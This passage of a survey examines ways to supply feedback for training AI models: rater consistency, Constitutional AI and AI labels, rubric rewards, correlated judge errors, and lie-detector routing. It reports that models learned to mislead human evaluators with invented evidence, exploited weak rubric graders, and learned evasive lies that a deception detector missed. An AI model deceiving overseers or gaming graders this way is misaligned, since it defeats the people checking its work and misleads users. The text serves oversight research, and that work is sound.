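The models' answers became hardly any more correct. Evaluators tried at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the training. Voting can't correct errors like these, because if each rater were wrong 58.5% of the time on every question, a majority of three would be right only 37% of the time.

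Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories short. For roughly 87% of the reading questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to identify the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones.

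Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used Llama 3.1 but left the stories cut, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text mattered. They didn't retrain the other two versions or repeat the human study. About a third of the programming prompts had also lost text, but nobody has measured how much that changed the result.

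Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check it. The second argument is reasonable, because people often approve work without reading its sources, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that answers the question. The human results are still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers after a model is trained against a judge that can't check them, though they are weak evidence of how often this happens when both the model and the judge have the information they need.

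### Keeping raters consistent

Raters can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice, and for atypia they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement between physicians may reflect each physician's own inconsistency.

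A rater's standards may drift over months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. The developer gives the rater the same items at intervals and compares the verdicts. If the verdicts change, the rater has changed, whereas a change in scores on new outputs might only mean that the AI model has improved. The set of repeated items has to be large enough to separate drift from chance. On 15 items, a rater who is right 90% of the time will get 13 or 14 correct on average, and one who has slipped to 80% will get 12, a difference that chance alone can produce. On 200 items the averages are 180 and 160, and chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large.

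In a large pool, few raters judge the same outputs. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had only two physician graders each, so most disputes there are between one physician and another. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate a shared set of 200 questions, then gave the other 3,600 to two physicians each. That let them compare every pair of raters without having all ten rate every question.

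Correcting strict and lenient raters towards a common standard would have done little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench, because the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from how particular physicians responded to particular cases, along with inconsistency.

Many projects send disputed cases to a senior expert for adjudication. This is affordable, but the expert's biases then decide those cases, and mistakes that all the raters agree on go uncorrected. In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, experts instead answer separately and give their reasons. A coordinator circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise them over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and an expert who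 has noticed an invented citation can tell the others instead of simply being outvoted.

This takes a lot of expert time, since five experts spending 20 minutes in each of three rounds use five hours on one output. The method makes more sense for writing criteria, settling the answers to calibration items and deciding a few important cases than for labelling training data. It also can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. Bowkis and colleagues list it as one way to improve human judgment on tasks where that judgment is systematically flawed, but they expect such measures to be insufficient.

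### Does enforcing agreement erase minority views?

Voting, adjudication and the removal of outliers all reduce several verdicts to one. Zhang and colleagues object that this treats reasonable differences as mistakes. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with the most disagreement. Training can also reduce the minority's influence far below its share of the vote. In the calculation above, a preference held by 60% of raters determined 98% of the model's answers, so the other 40% would rarely get the answer they wanted.

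A rater who disagrees with the others may not hold a view on the question at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion, and gave different answers when asked again. The researchers recommend repeating items, rewording them and varying their order before treating a disagreement as a difference in values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

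That result also shows how powerful the filter is. A person who struggles to choose between two considerations may answer inconsistently and still care about both. If such people are more common in some groups, removing them will leave those groups underrepresented. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection, and would give less weight to partly consistent answers and exclude only those that fail every test. Consistency isn't enough either, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a repeat test while answering a different question from everyone else.

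Borgohain and Mariathas prefer to keep the full distribution of labels, so that a test can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. The model still has to give each user an answer. It can ask the user or follow a stated preference when the dispute is about length or tone, but offering each side its preferred answer would be dangerous when the dispute is about whether a drug dose is safe. The dissenting physician may have noticed something the others missed, so the developer should find out why they disagreed before using the label.

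## Can AI raters working from written rules replace human labels?

Human raters cost money for every judgment, and two raters may interpret the same instructions differently. A developer can instead have a model judge outputs against written rules, replacing human labels with AI feedback. People still choose or approve the rules, but they no longer judge most of the outputs.

### Constitutional AI

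In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried replacing human labels with AI ratings for one part of an assistant's behaviour, avoiding harm. They still used human labels to teach the model to be helpful, but taught it to be harmless using 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels.

In the first stage, a model corrected its own answers. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with harmful requests, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer to remove it. The new answer advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. The researchers repeated the critique and revision for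 four rounds per prompt, using a randomly drawn principle in each round. They then trained a new model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, so they are poor evidence of what was wrong with the original answers. The revised answers were still generally less harmful, and large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first.

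In the second stage, AI comparisons replaced human ones. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate rater model received the conversation, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability the rater assigned to each answer, so a 70% probability for answer A became a label of 0.7. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

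Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it lost little helpfulness. But the researchers had told these workers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The human labels about harm came from an earlier project without that instruction, in which workers had favored replies like "I can't answer that". This change in the standard probably explains some of the AI-labelled model's lead. The result is weak evidence that models judge harm better than people do, but it shows a practical advantage of written rules. Anthropic could rewrite the 16 principles in an afternoon, while updating the human labels would have meant collecting them again.

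Training against AI labels also led to over-optimisation. Models trained for too long became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most sensitive answers. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, although the researchers judged the improvement only by reading examples.

### What AI labels cost

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels for the same task under the same conditions, which Bai and colleagues had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The study was done at Google with PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. Human evaluators compared the trained models with a baseline that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

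| Task and measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which may have impressed the evaluators. Correcting for length lowered the summarization figures to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels, which are still about equal.

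Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers two readings of each pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and the human figure is what Google charged for a simple classification task of about 300 words. Neither includes the cost of setting up the work or training the raters. The gap is much larger for expert work. The 100,000 expert judgments that cost $3.3 million in the earlier budget would cost $6,000 at the AI price. Long outputs cost more for a model to read, but at the $0.27 per research report that the *DRBench Pro* team paid, 100,000 labels would still cost only $27,000.

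Cheap AI labels can also keep feedback from going stale as the model changes. In a second version of the experiment, the AI rater scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. It always scored the current model's answers, so no new round of labelling was needed. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained this way 60% of the time over summaries from one trained with a reward model built with the same rater. Human raters would be too slow for this method. The model can still learn to exploit the AI rater's mistakes.

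### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic has kept the basic method but changed the kind of rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to generate several kinds of training data, including conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. These rankings do the same job as the AI comparisons of 2022. The announcement doesn't give the number of rankings, the share of human labels that remain, or how often people find errors in the AI labels. It shows that a leading laboratory trains on AI feedback, but not that AI feedback has replaced human judgment there.

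Anthropic moved away from short rules because a model may apply them badly in situations their writers hadn't foreseen. It acknowledges that fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps them for a few high-stakes matters, such as help with biological weapons. Relying less on rules makes an auditor's work harder, because careful readers are more likely to disagree about whether an answer shows good judgment than about whether it names a particular drug.

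### Turning a rubric into a reward

Rubrics take the opposite approach and divide quality into small questions. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. The score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

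HealthBench is a test. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same kind of scoring to train models. Since expert-written rubrics were scarce, they had GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models based the criteria on a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is then

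reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Pitfalls are worded positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a user reports half an hour of crushing chest pain. Answer A is one sentence telling the user to call an ambulance. Answer B explains that the pain could come from the heart, asks about other symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor this week.

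| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids suggesting that the user drive to hospital | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

The answers get the same reward, although following B could kill the user. The weights are wrong, even though every criterion is reasonable and the grader made no mistakes. If the developer raises the first weight to 3, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.39. Nobody has to grade the answers again, because each answer still meets the same criteria.

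During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, graded them. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but it was less transparent because nobody could see how the grader weighed one criterion against another.

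In one comparison, the team trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations. A model trained on scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric reached 23.9%. Physicians' rubrics raised this to 34.8%, and model-written rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Model-written rubrics made without reference answers raised it to only 32.0%. A model can write useful criteria when it has a good answer to work from, but someone has to supply that answer.

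GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers both in training and in the main test, so some of the gain may come from answers that happen to suit that grader. This can't explain the relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which have known answers. Rubrics are also useful where answers can be checked automatically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

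### How training exploits a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models from different companies served as checkers. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how many of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three checkers.

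| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the newly credited criteria in both subjects were false gains. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

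The false credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer had only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related statement as the required one. In the chest-pain example, a grader that treated "see a doctor this week" as a call for an ambulance would give the dangerous answer a perfect reward. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was almost the same. Splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what the answer must contain can prevent some of these mistakes.

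A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. On medical questions, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easy to list what an answer should mention but almost impossible to list every false statement it might contain. The imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by changing the weights.

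The checkers were also AI models. They agreed with medical and science experts about as much as experts agree with one another, but they could share some of the training graders' mistakes. Each configuration was trained only once.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers an easy partial remedy, which is to ignore a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step so that the model never has a fixed target. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. With this method, a stronger grader's scores on new questions rose by up to 3% on a difficult part of HealthBench and 7% on a set of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defective criteria before training starts. The two methods can work together, but repair addresses missing criteria more directly, since dropping criteria at random can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

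### Are AI raters more consistent?

The strongest reason to expect more consistent labels from a model is that it doesn't get tired and can apply the same instructions to every output. Developers don't always use it that way, however. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles for each comparison, so the model could judge two similar pairs by different rules. They found that this made the reward model more reliable than using one principle throughout.

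Being repeatable is also different from being right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses an AI rater's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a rater's error that changes each time it grades the same answer. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same short story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging nine independent gradings would reduce this to about 1.5 points but, as with human raters, would not reduce the bias. A rater with no noise would still make the same mistake every time, and training would reward answers that exploit it.

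Comparing an AI rater with people may not expose its bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Physicians agreed only 55% to 75% of the time, so a grader could match that rate while making its errors in one direction.

AI raters can also favour an answer because of its position, regardless of its content. Lee and colleagues showed their AI raters each pair of summaries twice, the second time in reverse order. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs and the smallest in 56%, so position rather than quality decided those pairs. The largest model usually favoured the first summary and the smaller ones the second. Averaging the two orders reduces the bias, but it doubles the cost and leaves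 many pairs close to a tie. These figures are from 2023 and current models may do better, though Findeis still lists position bias among the problems of AI raters in 2026. A rubric grader that sees one answer at a time avoids this bias.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In the summary task, giving more detailed instructions and asking the rater to reason first raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. The gain carried over to training, and evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions reduced agreement to 69.8%. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between a weaker grader's scores and their expert's scores varied by about ±0.1 across grading prompts.

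Changing the model that applies the written rules can change the scores, even if the wording stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models grade the same answers against the same criteria and compared them with the majority verdict of their three checkers. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed a criterion in 19.8% of judgments and wrongly failed one in 4.4%. For GPT-5 the figures were 4.1% and 2.9%. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 would therefore lower the share of criteria passed by about 14 percentage points on the same answers. Successive versions of one model may differ less, but a developer has to measure the difference before comparing old scores with new ones. Published HealthBench results need the same check, because OpenAI grades with GPT-4.1, while a public implementation, UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, uses GPT-4o-mini by default.

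### When raters make the same mistakes as the models they grade

Earlier studies found that models favour their own outputs, so developers often use a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show that this isn't enough. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. The researchers also gave each model the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure its true accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

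The measure of overlap is a relative of Cohen's kappa. It uses the probabilities two models assign to each option to calculate how often they would choose the same one, then compares that with how often independent models of the same accuracy would do so. Unlike a simple count of shared failures, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct.

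Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They tested models that are now old on multiple-choice questions, and a correlation doesn't show what causes the overlap. If the pattern holds for longer work, though, a panel of leading models gives less protection against errors than its size suggests.

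Suppose three graders are each wrong about 10% of criteria. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on one criterion in 1,000. If half of each grader's mistakes fall on the same criteria, all three will be wrong on at least 50 in 1,000. Human reviewers won't catch these shared mistakes if the developer sends them only the cases on which the graders disagree.

### What a human audit has to sample

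Defenders of AI feedback reply that people still write the rules and can check how the raters apply them. Bai and colleagues argue that this makes training more transparent, because anyone can read a short list of principles, but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of private labels add up to. This is a good argument for a constitution but a weaker one for rubrics written by a model. The rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' 40,000 questions contain between 280,000 and 800,000 criteria, which would take one person at least 4,600 hours to review at a minute each. People therefore end up approving the method for generating the criteria and reading only a sample of them.

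The auditor should oversample criteria that the rater has only recently begun to credit, because a random sample of all verdicts consists mostly of easy cases and criteria that the model already met before training. The check should be repeated as training continues. At the rates Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine with the weak grader, 200 newly credited criteria would include about 78 false credits early in training and 130 late in training, a difference too large to be due to chance. Checking 200 criteria at five minutes each takes about 17 hours of expert time. The sample should also include criteria that the rater rejected, since a grader that fails good answers teaches the model to stop giving them.

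Checking criteria one at a time can't reveal what the rubric omits. To find these omissions, experts who aren't shown the rubric have to compare whole answers from before and after training. They also need to review some cases on which every AI rater agreed, because those include any mistakes the raters share. Calibration items, which reveal drift in human raters, can also detect changes in an AI rater if the developer repeats them with every new version of the model or its instructions.

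Cheaper signals can help developers decide when to audit. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure rose and levelled off at nearly the same time as the checkers' scores, so developers could use it to help decide when to stop training, without consulting any other model. Findeis starts with a set of labels and derives written principles that would explain them. If the developer's rules require accuracy and the derived principles favour long answers, the raters aren't applying the rules as intended.

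These audits work when an expert could judge the output given enough time. If nobody can judge it, a person can still agree with the criterion "the program contains no security flaw" but can't tell whether the AI rater applied it correctly. Findeis gave AI raters tools such as web search and the ability to run code, which often, but not always, improved their labels. Tools can settle narrow questions, such as whether a program passes a given test, but someone still has to decide whether the tests cover what matters. Goel and colleagues warn that people will rely more on AI raters as models' mistakes become harder to find, which is also when the raters are most likely to make the same mistakes.

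## How far can a small amount of expert feedback be stretched?

AI raters are cheap enough to judge every output, but models trained on their ratings learn to exploit their mistakes. Experts judge better, but a developer can afford only a few of their judgments. If experts could judge the work given enough time, the developer can combine the two by using expert feedback to improve the AI rater, having experts judge the outputs that the AI rater is likely to misjudge, or using a small sample of expert judgments to correct the AI rater's average score.

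### Updating an AI rater with written feedback

Training against a weak AI rater usually helps for a while before over-optimisation sets in. Ye and Benton developed a method that tries to repeat this early gain. The model trains against a cheap AI rater, called the proxy, and stops when an expert's scores show that quality has begun to fall. The expert then writes detailed critiques of the model's latest answers, and the researchers use them to update the proxy before resuming training. Each round of feedback covers the model's current answers, which keeps the proxy up to date.

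They tested the method on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, learned to write 1,000-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for an alignment research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the stand-in. A good plan had to be detailed enough to follow without further design decisions and short enough to finish in about a week. In both tasks, the proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

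The researchers first trained directly on the expert's scores to see how much improvement was possible. This training used on the order of 100,000 expert gradings and raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of that gain each alternative method recovered and how many times fewer expert gradings it used.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
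|---|---|---|
| Plain weak grader | 8% | 39% |
| Updating the proxy's prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the proxy, less feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the proxy, more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the most successful prompt-based version, the expert model read ten answers with its own grades and the proxy's, then wrote a rubric to bring the two sets of grades closer together. For the stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, measured how closely the scores from each rubric tracked the expert's on 800 answers, and averaged the scores from the best three. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded another 100 answers to check for over-optimisation. Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking progress.

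The stories improved little after the first update. For the research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain weak grader, which had already recovered 39% of the gain. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may need less guidance on how to grade. The two tasks also differed in subject and expert, so the experiment can't show that capability was the reason. The weak grader's result also required expert labour, since the expert evaluated the model every 50 to 100 steps to show when to stop.

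Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy itself, worked much better. In the story runs that recovered the whole gain, the expert graded 20,000 answers at the start and 10,000 more in each later round. Starting with 3,000 and adding 1,500 per round still recovered about 80% of it. Starting with far fewer can make the proxy worse, because fine-tuning on a few examples initially made it agree less with the expert.

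The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, so a proxy trained only on scores has to infer the reason. Such a proxy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the largest runs. In another version, the researchers gave the proxy the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own gradings, and trained it on those that didn't mention the critique. This worked as well as training it to copy the expert's full gradings on the same amount of data.

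Fresh expert feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with proxies saved from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original model's answers, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well at the start, so a developer who tested them only on the original model's answers could not have told which would recover the whole gain.

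Neither of the two methods the researchers tried for choosing which answers to give the expert produced a better proxy than picking at random. One chose answers on which the proxy's own scores varied most, and the other chose answers on which the proxy and expert disagreed most. The researchers chose from a pool of only about 100 answers and used the choices to write prompts, so better selection could still help when fine-tuning on thousands. The second method also requires the expert to grade the whole pool first.

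These savings are in the number of gradings. The saving in a human expert's time might be smaller, because direct training needs only a score for each answer, while the proxy needs a critique. If a score takes 20 minutes and a critique takes an hour, a threefold saving in gradings saves no time. A twentyfold saving, from 150,000 scores to 7,500 critiques, is still worthwhile, because at $100 an hour it would cut the cost from $5 million to $750,000.

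Opus was also a more convenient expert than a person would be, because it graded every answer under the same instructions and wrote long critiques without tiring. Human experts differ in their standards, so a proxy that learns from several of them may receive contradictory advice. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer, which may have made Opus's judgments easier to imitate. With two tasks and one or two runs per method, the results are good evidence that a small amount of written feedback can help a lot, but weak evidence for any particular saving with human experts.

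### Sending only some outputs to people

A developer can also leave the AI rater as it is and send people the outputs where their labels help most, an approach called routing. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the MultiPref comparisons of chatbot answers, which had both human and AI labels. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and used the results to predict how well a new mixture would work, based on features of the prompts. The mixture with the best prediction produced a better reward model than human labels or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

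Training such a router requires human labels on many outputs that it will later assign to AI, so it saves money only if the developer can reuse it on new data. Human labels can also improve the AI labels directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, gave an AI rater examples that humans had checked, selected for each new comparison. The rater's labels then matched a trusted set of human labels more often than labels from AI or people working alone.

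Many routers send difficult cases to a stronger model, on the assumption that it will get them right. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which labels e-commerce data, can also send cases to human reviewers. Reviewers can then handle cases that no model should decide, and their labels help calibrate the system.

If experts review only the cases where an AI rater has low confidence, they miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Suppose the rater judges 10,000 outputs. It has low confidence in 1,000 of its judgments, and 40% of those are wrong. It has high confidence in the other 9,000, and 5% of those are wrong. Sending every low-confidence case to an expert would correct 400 mistakes but leave 450, more than half the total. Ayankoya, Kuyoro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Human Oversight for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose sending people cases from high-risk fields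 such as medicine and law as well as uncertain ones. That would catch some high-confidence mistakes where they could do the most harm, but people would also have to review many correct judgments.

### Using a lie detector as the router

A persuasive lie is especially hard to route to an expert, because the cheap labeller has no reason to doubt it. Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a method from the research organisation FAR.AI, looks for signs of lying inside the model that wrote the answer. Researchers record the model's internal activity on examples they know to be truthful or deceptive, and train a simple classifier to distinguish the two. Answers that the classifier flags go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and a cheap labeller judges the rest. The labels are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

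Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested SOLiD on 65,000 scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. In place of labellers, they used a formula that gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the simulated cheap labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

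The number of expensive labels depends on how common lies are:

labels = L/f + N × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f))

Here L is the number of known lies needed to train the detector, f is the share of answers that are lies, and N is the number of answers to label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful answers it flags. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, training the detector takes 300 lies, and the detector flags 80% of lies and 5% of truthful answers. The developer needs 3,000 labels to find the 300 lies and 15,000 to review the flagged answers, or 18,000 in total.

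Using those 18,000 labels for random checks would catch only 15% of lies, so a lie would receive an average reward of 1.55, more than a truthful answer would. With the detector, the average reward for a lie is −0.4. Random checks can also work when lies are common. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, half the answers were lies, and SOLiD used so many expensive labels that the same number of random checks would also have removed the incentive to lie.

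### Learning to evade the detector

SOLiD still rewards an undetected lie more than the truth, so training can produce a model that lies in ways the detector misses. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. The model lied 93% of the time when the detector caught 57% of lies, and 8% of the time when the detector caught 95%.

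In one scenario, a museum exhibit contained invented claims about a company's environmental record, and a visitor asked whether anyone had independently verified them. The detector assigned a plain false "yes" a probability above 99.99% of being a lie. A trained model instead answered that the goals were part of the company's "verified corporate strategies" and needed no independent verification. This was also false, but the detector assigned it a 0.06% probability of being a lie.

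With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty for drifting from the original model led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. Training on fixed pairs of answers was also safer than reinforcement learning. It kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model did not try out new answers and so could not learn which ones escaped detection. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. The separate monitor is important because a fall in detected lies could mean either more honesty or better evasion.

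Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers containing undetected lies fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. It is encouraging that the more capable models didn't just become better at evading the detector. However, the larger models were already more honest before reinforcement learning, which explains part of the decline, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size. The largest Llama model is also still far from trustworthy, since about one in seven of its answers contained undetected lies.

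Experts may have to review many more truthful answers when the detector is trained on a different kind of data. When trained on matching data, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama answers and 1.9% of truthful Qwen answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained detectors on MASK, a different set of truthful and deceptive statements, those rates rose to 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. If 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, raising the false positive rate from 0.3% to 43% increases the number of answers for expert review from about 11,000 to 57,000. Changing only which model wrote the answers can also cause many false positives. In one test, a detector trained on other models' text flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

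A variant called SOLiD-Defer stops using the expensive labeller once the detector is trained, and gives every flagged answer a negative reward. In Cundy and Gleave's main setting, this would save 48,600 expensive labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that SOLiD-Defer performed about as well as the full method when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with undetected lies in roughly 10% to 20% of answers.

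The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs showed lying increase again at the highest detection rates, where the detector also flagged more truthful answers. The later study found no such increase, even when the detector flagged about half of the truthful answers. Neither could show whether punishing truthful answers makes a model less useful, because the scenarios don't measure how helpful an answer is.

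Every lie in these experiments contradicted information in the conversation, so another model could have caught many of them by reading the text. SOLiD would be more valuable for lies about information that only the model has, but nobody has yet tested it on those. The simulated labellers also followed a fixed rule with some random variation, which is simpler than how people judge.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

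Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as the share of a model's answers that experts would accept. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to estimate it from many AI labels and a few expert ones. The AI rater judges everything, experts judge a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the AI rater's average:

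estimate = AI average on all outputs − average of (AI label − expert label) on the sample

Suppose an AI rater approves 79% of 100,000 outputs. Experts then check a separate random sample of 500, which the AI rater also judges, with these results:

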